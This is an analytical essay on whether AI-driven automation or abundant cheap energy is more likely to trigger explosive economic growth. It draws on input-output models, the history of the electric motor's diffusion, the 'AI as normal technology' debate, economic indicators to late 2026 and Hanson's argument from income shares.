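Binder's method deals with the problem of the car plant and the power station. The economist Wassily Leontief developed *input-output analysis* in the 1930s by recording what every industry buys from every other. An aluminum smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry holds. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

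Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. An invented economy with only two goods shows how it works:

| | To make one machine a year | To make one power plant a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines tied up | 1 | 2 |
| Power plants tied up | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The economy in this example grows fastest when it has about 29 power plants for every 100 machines. In a year, 63 of the machines use 25 of the power plants to make 63 new machines. The other 37 machines use the remaining 4 power plants to make 18 new power plants. Both stocks grow by 63%, with every machine and power plant in use.

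The general method is to treat the table as a matrix and find its largest eigenvalue, λ. In this case, λ is the larger solution of

(1 − λ)(0.2 − λ) = 2 × 0.4

which is about 1.58. This is the number of years the economy would need to build a complete copy of itself if the new machines and power plants sat unused until the end. The growth rate is 1/λ, or about 0.63 a year. If new equipment starts work as soon as it is ready, the stock doubles in 1.58 × ln 2, or about 1.1 years.

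If power becomes free, the economy needs no power plants, and the only entry left is the 1 in the top left corner. The growth rate rises by more than 50%, to 1 per year, and the doubling time falls to 0.7 years.

But the example assumes that nobody has to work. Suppose instead that every machine and every power plant needs one worker, and the country has 129 workers. The economy cannot grow beyond 100 machines and 29 power plants, however much it saves. If power becomes free, the 29 power workers can move to new machines, which raises the limit to 129 machines. Cheap energy therefore speeds up growth in an automated economy, but raises output only once in an economy that depends on people.

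Binder applies the same method to the American tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output. He measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change so much that GDP would be hard to interpret.

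This is faster than the automated economy in the AK example, which would take almost three years to double even if it saved everything. Binder's economy grows faster because it stops building things that don't help it grow, such as shops and houses. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Robots make up only 1.4%, and data centers 0.5%.

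Binder concludes in the article that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not affect growth much. In the technical version, however, the tenfold increase lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's factory hours. That growth would still be extraordinary, so his main conclusion holds, but the price of machine labor matters more than he suggests.

### Whether this is an AI account

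Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology apart from the AI and robots themselves. The AI in his model doesn't get smarter, and all the growth comes from machines that build machines. His argument is much like the old abundance argument, with AI in place of the missing supervisors.

His best evidence that AI is still the trigger comes from old input-output tables. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* repeats the calculation for earlier years and finds that the maximum growth rate with free labor was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. Since then, American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but means that the economy has more to copy. (Binder thinks that a robot economy could bring some of the older methods back and, with other changes, double every four to eight months.)

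By this measure, American industry could have doubled in well under a year in 1947 if it had had an unlimited supply of free workers. It had plenty of coal, steel and machine tools, but it lacked labor that a factory can make, and it still does. If AI supplies that labor, AI would trigger rapid growth that industry already has the physical capacity for.

The energy source makes a large difference to how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. With factories running around the clock, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* gives a doubling time for the economy of about 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 on nuclear power and 18 on solar power with batteries. These figures use projected costs for 2030 and ignore construction delays. At today's costs, Binder expects an economy without fossil fuels to take closer to two years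 than one to double. The solar figure is also optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage, which he agrees is not enough. Very cheap clean energy could therefore almost halve the doubling time, but none of these economies would grow this fast if they still needed human workers.

The abundance side's remaining argument is that Binder's economy may not need AI as capable as he assumes. He points out that whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers doesn't affect the growth rate, because the growing economy consists mostly of construction, machining and assembly. If fairly narrow software could run all of that, the explosion might start before AGI exists, and people would probably remember it as a revolution in robotics. The trigger would still be software that can control machines, but that software would be far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

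Abundance would come late. Binder expects physical goods to get more expensive before they get cheaper, because investors would at first outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might also employ more people than they do now for a while.

### What could slow it down

Today's economy is not set up to copy itself, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and very few machine tools. Somebody would have to build the first generation of automated factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder models this change without letting consumption fall below its present level. If the economy saves half of its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Power is the slowest important industry to grow, since it is already large and its plants are expensive. This is a good argument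 for building a lot of power stations early, and it means energy matters more at the start of the boom than later.

Factories take time to build, typically one to two years, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. A fast-growing economy loses more to delays, because materials stuck in a half-built factory could have doubled elsewhere. Even so, an average wait of two years for new buildings would only raise Binder's doubling time from about 11 months to 17.

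Chip production may be harder to scale up. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* objected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be impossible at any level of spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but added that he had not studied the problem in detail. Even a small part can hold back the economy if nobody can make it quickly enough, though its small share does mean there would be plenty of money to spend on increasing production.

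Some tasks might also need people for a long time. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to master most of the remaining tasks by then. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people can switch tasks. If the last task is repairing the machines that make chips, a country can't retrain its accountants and waiters to do it in four years. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti take the opposite view to Binder's. They call the tasks that still need people "weak links" and expect them to restrain explosive growth. The two views may be closer than they sound, because a 20-fold increase in physical output within five years would be a singularity-like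 transformation even if growth then stopped.

Governments could also forbid it. Binder doubts that a ban would last because anyone who broke it would gain too much, which is much the same reason Erdil and Besiroglu give. If the United States gave up the robots while China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay, which only has to hold in the few countries that can make advanced chips. Binder's fastest estimates assume that AI eliminates all waiting for permits.

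Finally, production can keep growing only if there is demand for what it makes. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could absorb three or four doublings. That much growth would already change society beyond recognition. Further growth would need some other motive, and other readers suggested an arms race.

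Vasco Grilo, who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and he accepts in his technical posts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. He mainly shows that the physical economy could grow much faster than these economists expect, so they need to argue about whether the technology will arrive.

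### Robots in late 2026

So far, the number of robots is nowhere near doubling every year. The International Federation of Robotics counts 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier (*Press Releases*, 2026). At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. There are 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Most repeat preprogrammed motions, and people still build and install them.

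Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. According to Fortune (2026), manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 in 2025. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that they shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. The figures come from the research firm Counterpoint. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count of 19,100 for the first half of the year, which is still nearly four times the number a year earlier. It also reports forecasts of 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. In Binder's model, the world would have more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation.

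Few of the new humanoid robots are used in manufacturing. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* puts over 60% of shipments in entertainment, performance, data collection and research, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in logistics. The manufacturing share amounts to fewer than 3,000 robots in six months, compared with more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots a year. TechNode's report puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" could include many robots that greet visitors. The largest manufacturer, AGIBOT, expects to have about 1,000 of its robots in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year.

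La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that Toyota may need 400,000 robots of all kinds from 2028, mostly ordinary industrial equipment, some of it to replace old machines. Vedomosti writes that Toyota is bringing in 400,000 humanoids, an example of how headlines can make the change look bigger than it is.

One of the better factory trials took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* reports that humanoids from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts there in 1,250 hours of work over 11 months. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, assuming it works around the clock. If it worked only as many hours a month as in the BMW trial, it would need about nine months, even if it worked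 as well as a person during those hours.

Binder thinks robots lack control rather than strength or precision. Industrial arms have been more precise than human ones for over fifty years, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery. A machine can do skilled physical work if something competent is controlling it. If he is right, the number of robots will be a poor indicator of how close an industrial explosion is until AI can control them well, and that number could then rise very quickly.

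## The case that neither will cause a sudden break

AI and abundant energy could both be as powerful as their supporters expect and still change society slowly. A technology affects an economy only when people use it, and they may need decades to rearrange their work around it. Economists call the spread of a technology *diffusion*.

The tractor took more than 70 years to reach its potential, according to Arena Magazine's *The diffusion dilemma*, although mechanized farming eventually raised American GDP by 8%. Sometimes the old technology grows alongside the new one. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* quotes an agricultural census of 1860 on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses", which the census linked to the spread of railroads. If AI or cheap energy spreads this slowly, the total change could be enormous without a sudden break.

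### Why factories took forty years to use the electric motor

The electric motor is the classic case, and it bears on both sides of the question because it was an energy technology that required people to reorganize their work. The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared it with the computer, writing that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

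*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

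Factories began using electric motors in about 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but work inside went on much as before. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Owners could get rid of the shafts altogether only when every machine had its own motor.

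Most of the benefit came from that last step, and saving energy was the smaller part of it. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

But this usually meant building a new factory while the old one still worked. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that replacing serviceable plants was unprofitable for a long time. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David on another reason: people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and it took time to build up a body of architects and engineers who knew how to do this.

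In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery. They overtook steam by about 1920 and supplied 78% in 1929. Productivity followed the same schedule. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labor and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, with improvement in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

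Even this surge was far from a singularity. Productivity across the whole private economy rose by about 22% in the decade, or 2% a year.

Other changes also contributed to the electric motor's boom. David and Wright note that the price of electricity from utilities fell substantially after 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose to 50% to 70% above their level of a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labor well. Investors were also willing to pay for new plants. If the trigger is whichever ingredient arrives last, the motor didn't trigger the boom, because it had already been available for more than thirty years.

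### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. They compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound. But in the September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology," they say these effects will be gradual even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use programming as the example. Language models are the new capability, and an AI code editor is a product based on it. Early adopters then use such products to make simple apps. In the last stage, people and organizations adapt, perhaps with software tailored to each user. Companies can speed up the first two stages by themselves, but the last may require new laws or the agreement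 of many organizations. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. An AI company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may hardly use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

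Even heavy use of AI may not help the economy much. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many arguments, each side works harder to answer the other and the public gains little.

Their most ambitious claim is that self-improving AI would not remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI. A model can't change a licensing law by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, which became harder to believe after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

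Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting political events. That prediction already looks doubtful. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on a broader set of questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025. Even if the prediction fails, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy, because their economic argument concerns how AI is used rather than its ability.

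In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evidence was mounting that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They still expected AI to affect jobs slowly, and cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average and unemployment below 5%. They make an exception for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organization to adopt the technology. A sudden disaster therefore remains possible even if slow diffusion makes any boom gradual.

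### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who also studied the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, starts from a model in which computers and software improve quickly while the number of workers stays fixed. If this "information capital" can replace workers easily enough, growth accelerates without limit. In one simulation, in which it improves by 10% a year, growth goes off the charts after about 70 years. The model suggests six signs to look for:

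| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Unclear |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from the threshold |
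| Official figures miss a productivity boom | No |

His threshold was economic growth of 20% a year, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

His data ended before modern AI, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* runs an updated version with twelve indicators. Five cover three of his signs, and the other seven, such as interest rates and electricity generation, are new. For each indicator, the researchers simulate what might have happened if its trend had gone flat after 2010. They call the evidence for a transformation mild if the real figure is higher than at least 80% of the simulations, and strong if higher than 95%.

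On July 1, 2026, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence of transformation and two showed strong evidence. Chance alone would produce mild or strong evidence in two or three, so six is more than expected. But the two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising long before ChatGPT, and under this method the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence. Growth in output and productivity showed no break. The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation.

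One of the new indicators is particularly useful for judging the prospects of an industrial explosion. It measures the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital rather than labor, counting all the suppliers. In an economy where machines build machines without people, that share would be 100%. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

These tests can detect a growth explosion that has begun, but they are of little use in predicting one that is two years away. If the explosion depended on AI crossing some threshold of ability, the statistics might show little sign of it beforehand.

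### The economic record to December 2026

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. In a $31 trillion economy, 0.3% is about $93 billion. If the economy were growing by 30% a year, it would add that much about every four days. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large".

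Other estimates vary widely. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that some calculations put AI's share of American growth in 2025 as high as 92%, while Goldman Sachs says that AI investment made "basically zero" difference. The disagreement is largely about imports. Computer equipment accounts for about three quarters of the cost of an AI data center, much of it comes from Asia, and GDP excludes goods made abroad. The research firm Capital Economics falls in between, estimating that AI contributed 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

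These figures all measure how much AI infrastructure is being built, rather than the work AI does. Judging AI by them is a bit like judging electricity in 1900 by spending on power stations.

So far, the construction has made some goods scarcer. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. Investment in buildings other than data centers has been shrinking since the start of 2025. This is roughly what Binder expects early in an industrial explosion, but an ordinary investment boom would look the same.

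AI is common at work but not yet central to it. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites one survey that found a decrease in use at work and others that found continued growth.

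AI has affected profits even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

The clearest sign of a large effect may be in hiring. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause. AI probably doesn't explain all of it, because the fall began when chatbots were new and much less capable.

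These effects are modest given what AI can already do. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs, released by Anthropic and OpenAI, that settle a question about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

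The gap between what AI can do and its economic effect so far is good evidence that brilliance at some tasks does not quickly make a country richer. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, partly because many of these abilities are only months old. Electric motors had changed factories little by 1900 but later proved important. People who expect explosive growth also predict small effects at this stage, because they think growth will take off only when AI can do nearly all the work, including the tasks that now limit the rest.

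### Whether AI would spread faster than the motor

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The best reason to agree is that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt to existing jobs. A company doesn't rebuild its office when it hires an accountant, and an AI worker could start just as easily if it could read the same emails, use the same software and ask the same colleagues for help.

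The mill at Taftville is a reason for caution, because replacing its engine with a motor was also easy and changed little. But the mill still had the same number of looms and weavers, whereas AI workers would add to the workforce. A firm could get much more work done without first finding a better way to organize the work.

AI could also weaken both of David's reasons for the delay. Factory owners kept old plants because they still worked, but much office work needs little equipment beyond a computer, which AI can also use. There was also a shortage of people who knew how to design an electric factory, but once an AI system has learned to reorganize an insurance office, its owner can copy it for every customer who wants it.

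Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that explosive growth would be only slightly slower if spending on AI workers took effect gradually, over a few years. This answers the concern that data centers take time to build, but it doesn't cover the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind, which come from customers who can't or won't change how they work.

Programming at the AI companies shows how quickly AI can spread. AI already writes most of Google's production code, only a few years after the first useful coding tools. But these companies are unusually eager to use AI, and no regulator has to approve each change to their code. A hospital would adopt the same AI more slowly.

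Slow diffusion is a bigger problem for the view that abundance will come first. Cheap energy and self-copying factories have to replace furnaces, trucks and buildings that still work, just as the electric motor had to replace working equipment. AI may avoid some of this delay in offices, but not in factories until it can control robots well.

### Physical ceilings on growth

Even a technology that spread instantly could not grow forever. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon growing energy use would reach the limits of the Earth. The time is

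t = k / r

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's energy use. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much energy as people now use, so k is about 9.1. At 3% growth, energy use would reach this ceiling in about 300 years. At 15%, it would double every 4.6 years and get there in about 60, after 13 doublings.

Fusion would not raise the ceiling much. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to provide more than 20 million times the energy of all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. But nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that after 67 years of 15% growth, the waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Trouble would start much earlier. After about 27 years, the heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs,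 which would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C on top of any greenhouse warming. (Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway.)

The 15% figure is the weak point, because it is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centers and Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all energy use. If only data centers grew that fast, their energy use alone would reach the solar ceiling in about 100 years. That is still soon by historical standards, because exponential growth quickly makes up for a small start.

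Practical limits could matter long before the astronomical ones. Suppose solar panels covered 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of the United States. If half the sunlight reached the ground and the panels turned 20% of it into electricity, they would supply almost nine times as much energy as people use today. At 15% growth, energy use would exceed that supply in less than 15 years.

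But if physical output grew in step with energy use, nine times today's energy would bring the world most of the way to the point where, by Binder's estimate, everyone could live like a wealthy American. At 15% growth a year, energy use would multiply tenfold in about 15 years and a hundredfold in 31, when it would still be only about 1% of the solar ceiling. Output can also grow faster than energy use. By Devine's figures, the American economy used 44% less energy per dollar of output in 1980 than in 1920.

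## How far one cheap input can change the whole economy

Physical limits leave room for a far larger economy than today's, so the more urgent question is whether any single technology could make the economy grow fast enough to approach them. Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that neither cheap energy nor cheap manufacturing could do this, because people spend too little of their income on either. Most income in rich countries pays for human labor, so he thinks only a technology that makes labor cheap could speed up growth across the whole economy.

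This is the most direct argument that AI is more likely than abundance to trigger a singularity-like transformation, and anyone can check it against ordinary economic statistics. But the same reasoning implies a limit on what AI can achieve if it does only part of people's work.

### Where the money goes

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) points out that making almost anything takes many inputs, such as land, energy, machines, trained people and regulatory approval. If one becomes much cheaper, the others soon limit production. He expected that even almost free electricity generation would have only a minor short-term effect on the economy, because most of what customers pay is for delivery.

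Another reason Hanson expected little from a narrow technology is that investors race to be first with a promising project, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. Software companies, for example, fought hard to supply the main operating system for personal computers because they knew how much the winner would earn. In Hanson's model, a technology therefore speeds up growth only if it raises the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, which requires improving almost every kind of capital.

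In 1998 Hanson doubted that any single technology could change the whole economy quickly. Two years later he made an exception for AI and for "uploading", which means copying a human brain into a computer. He compared them with nanotechnology in an email exchange, *Re: No nanotech before AI* (Hanson 2000). Manufacturing was then about 17% of the American economy, and about a fifth of income went to physical capital such as machines and buildings. Manufacturing's physical capital therefore received about 3.5% of income, and making it free would be worth roughly one year of economic growth.

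Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum extends the comparison to other industries. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transportation and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy, and manufacturing makes up less than 10% of the US economy. Wages make up about two thirds of income. Another Hanson essay, quoted in Saint-Andre's *Uncharted Waters*, puts gas and electricity at 2% of income, manufacturing at about 5% and labor at 70%. Hanson's manufacturing figures vary so much partly because some count the whole industry and others only its capital.

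The shares have changed since then, but not enough to undermine the argument. Manufacturing is now about 10% of the American economy, and energy accounts for about 6% of spending, depending on the price of oil. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which means labor's share fell from 67% to 58%.

### Why shares work for small changes only

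Using an input's share of spending to measure its importance has a formal basis. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one sector raises total output according to the sector's size:

% change in output = (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in sector's productivity

If power companies' sales equal 4% of GDP and the companies become 1% more productive, the economy's output rises by 0.04%. This is because an input's price shows how much a little more of it would add to output, which is also why energy's weight is set equal to its share of costs.

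Hulten's theorem weights each industry by its total sales. American factories sell about $7 trillion of goods a year, a little under a quarter of GDP. Manufacturing's own share of GDP is 10%, because much of the value of those goods comes from what factories buy from other firms. An invention that saved materials as well as labor and machinery would therefore be worth more than the 10% share suggests.

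But Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares electricity with Walmart. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, so by the theorem the same sudden loss of productivity should do equal damage in either. Yet a country that lost half its electricity would suffer far more than one that lost half its Walmarts, because people can shop elsewhere.

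Economists measure this difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of energy falls by 10% compared with other inputs. If the elasticity is 1, firms use about 10% more energy relative to everything else, and energy's share of spending stays the same. If it is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, so the share falls. At that lower elasticity, when energy becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its use falls, so a small share of spending can become a large one.

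The oil crises of the 1970s show how much a change in an input's share of spending can matter. Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972 and $31 after the second crisis, in 1979. Spending on oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%, and Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Hulten's rule multiplies that fall by oil's original share of GDP, which gives a loss of 0.23% of world output (1.8% × 13%). Using the average of the shares before and after the crises gives a loss of 0.61% (4.7% × 13%).

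The size of the loss is uncertain, since Baqaee and Farhi's 2017 draft had put it at 2.4% instead of 0.61%, but allowing for the changing share roughly tripled the estimate in both versions. Even the 2.4% figure covers only the direct effect on production, not indirect effects through investment or employment.

Cheap energy helps the economy less than scarce energy hurts it, because the same effect that magnifies losses also reduces gains. In Baqaee and Farhi's model of the American economy, a large productivity loss in oil and gas does more damage than the same loss in retail, an industry with similar sales, but a productivity gain in oil and gas does less good than one in retail. The model fits the economist James Hamilton's finding that oil price increases have affected the economy much more than decreases.

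Industries that improve quickly get cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, while slow ones such as education and health care take up more of it. Over decades, this shift slows growth, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that American productivity rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have risen by 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 share.

### Unlimited energy and unlimited labor

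A simple example shows how large the gains could be. Suppose energy has a 6% share of spending, and the elasticity between energy and everything else is 0.5. If Y is output, E is energy and X is all other inputs, each measured as a multiple of today's amount, then

1/Y = 0.06/E + 0.94/X

Today all three equal 1. If energy becomes unlimited and the other inputs stay fixed, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.94, or about 1.06, a gain of about 6%.

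For labor with a 65% share, the equation becomes

1/Y = 0.65/L + 0.35/K

where L is labor and K is everything else. Unlimited labor raises output to 1/0.35, or about 2.9 times today's level. At the 2023 share of 58%, it would be about 2.4 times. Smaller changes in either input have these effects:

| Amount of the input, compared with today | Output if the input is energy | Output if the input is labor |
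|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Double | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Ten times | 1.06 | 2.41 |
| Unlimited | 1.06 | 2.86 |

Cutting the economy's energy supply by nine tenths would reduce output by about a third, while increasing it tenfold would raise output by only 6%. Nearly all the benefit of unlimited energy would come from that first tenfold increase.

If Ayres and Warr's followers are right that energy's true weight is about 0.35, unlimited energy would raise output by 54%. That would greatly improve living standards, but like the other gains in the example, it would happen only once. A 6% gain spread over ten years adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which then returns to its old rate.

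Unlimited labor would also give a one-time gain if the economy had to make do with its existing machines. But investment can already supply more of almost everything except workers. With labor fixed, even unlimited investment in everything else would raise output to only 1/0.65, or 1.54 times today's level. (Real economies have grown far beyond such limits by inventing things, which the example leaves out.)

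Full automation removes this limit, as in the AK model, because investment then increases labor along with every other input. Automating labor can therefore change the growth rate itself.

### What the abundance side can answer

Like Ayres, some people argue that energy must matter far more than its 6% share. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes that sharp rises in the oil price seem to affect the economy more than the size of the oil industry would suggest. This suggests that energy shortages are harmful, but it does not show that a country with enough energy would gain much from having ten times as much. Water is even more essential than energy, but a household that has enough gains little from having more.

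A better reply is that cheap energy would create new uses. The equation describes today's economy, in which nobody has designed products or cities around nearly free power. Hanson predicted a minor effect only for the short term, and he expected new ways of organizing the production and transport of electricity to develop later. The electric motor is a good precedent, since factories eventually gained more from rearranging their work than from saving energy.

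New uses for energy would make it a better substitute for other inputs, raising the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity would have to be about 0.94 for unlimited energy to match the 2.9-fold gain from unlimited labor. Even at that elasticity, a thousandfold increase in energy would raise output by only about 41%. New uses could also give energy a much larger weight in production, but anyone making that case would have to identify them.

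Computing is the best modern test of how far new uses can expand a cheap input's role in the economy, and decades of rapid progress have not made it dominant. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and people have found uses for computers that nobody imagined then. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than its use grew. The AI boom may push the share back up.

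The case for nanotechnology is stronger, because a factory that can make almost anything affects many industries. In the email exchange of 2000, John Clark objected that Hanson's 3.5% was far too low. He wrote that nanotechnology would take over farming and construction as well as manufacturing. Most transportation would be pointless if people could make things where they needed them, and nobody would call a repairman if a new machine cost almost nothing. Hanson replied that Clark was assuming a technology much better than atomically precise factories, one that could also serve meals and give haircuts.

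Clark was right that the effects would spread beyond manufacturing, but the industries he lists don't change the result much until services are included. Hanson's figures for farming, mining, transportation, construction and manufacturing (at the full 17%) add up to about 27% of the economy. If all five became free, including the labor in them, output would rise by about 36% in the example. To raise output much more, nanotechnology would have to automate labor by replacing service workers such as waiters and mechanics.

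Hanson grants that self-copying factories could set off a sudden cascade, but even in his scenario of cheap factories in every home, people still pay for energy, raw materials, design, marketing, waste disposal and regulation. If self-copying factories made every machine and building free, but people still had to operate them, output would rise by the same 54% as before. The cascade can continue only if the factories' labor is automated too.

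Saint-Andre objects that Hanson compares a few percent of income for farming or construction with 70% for labor, even though farms and building sites employ people too. The objection is correct as accounting, because the shares divide the same income in two ways, by industry and by type of input. Free construction would include the builders' labor, so adding the two kinds of share would count that labor twice.

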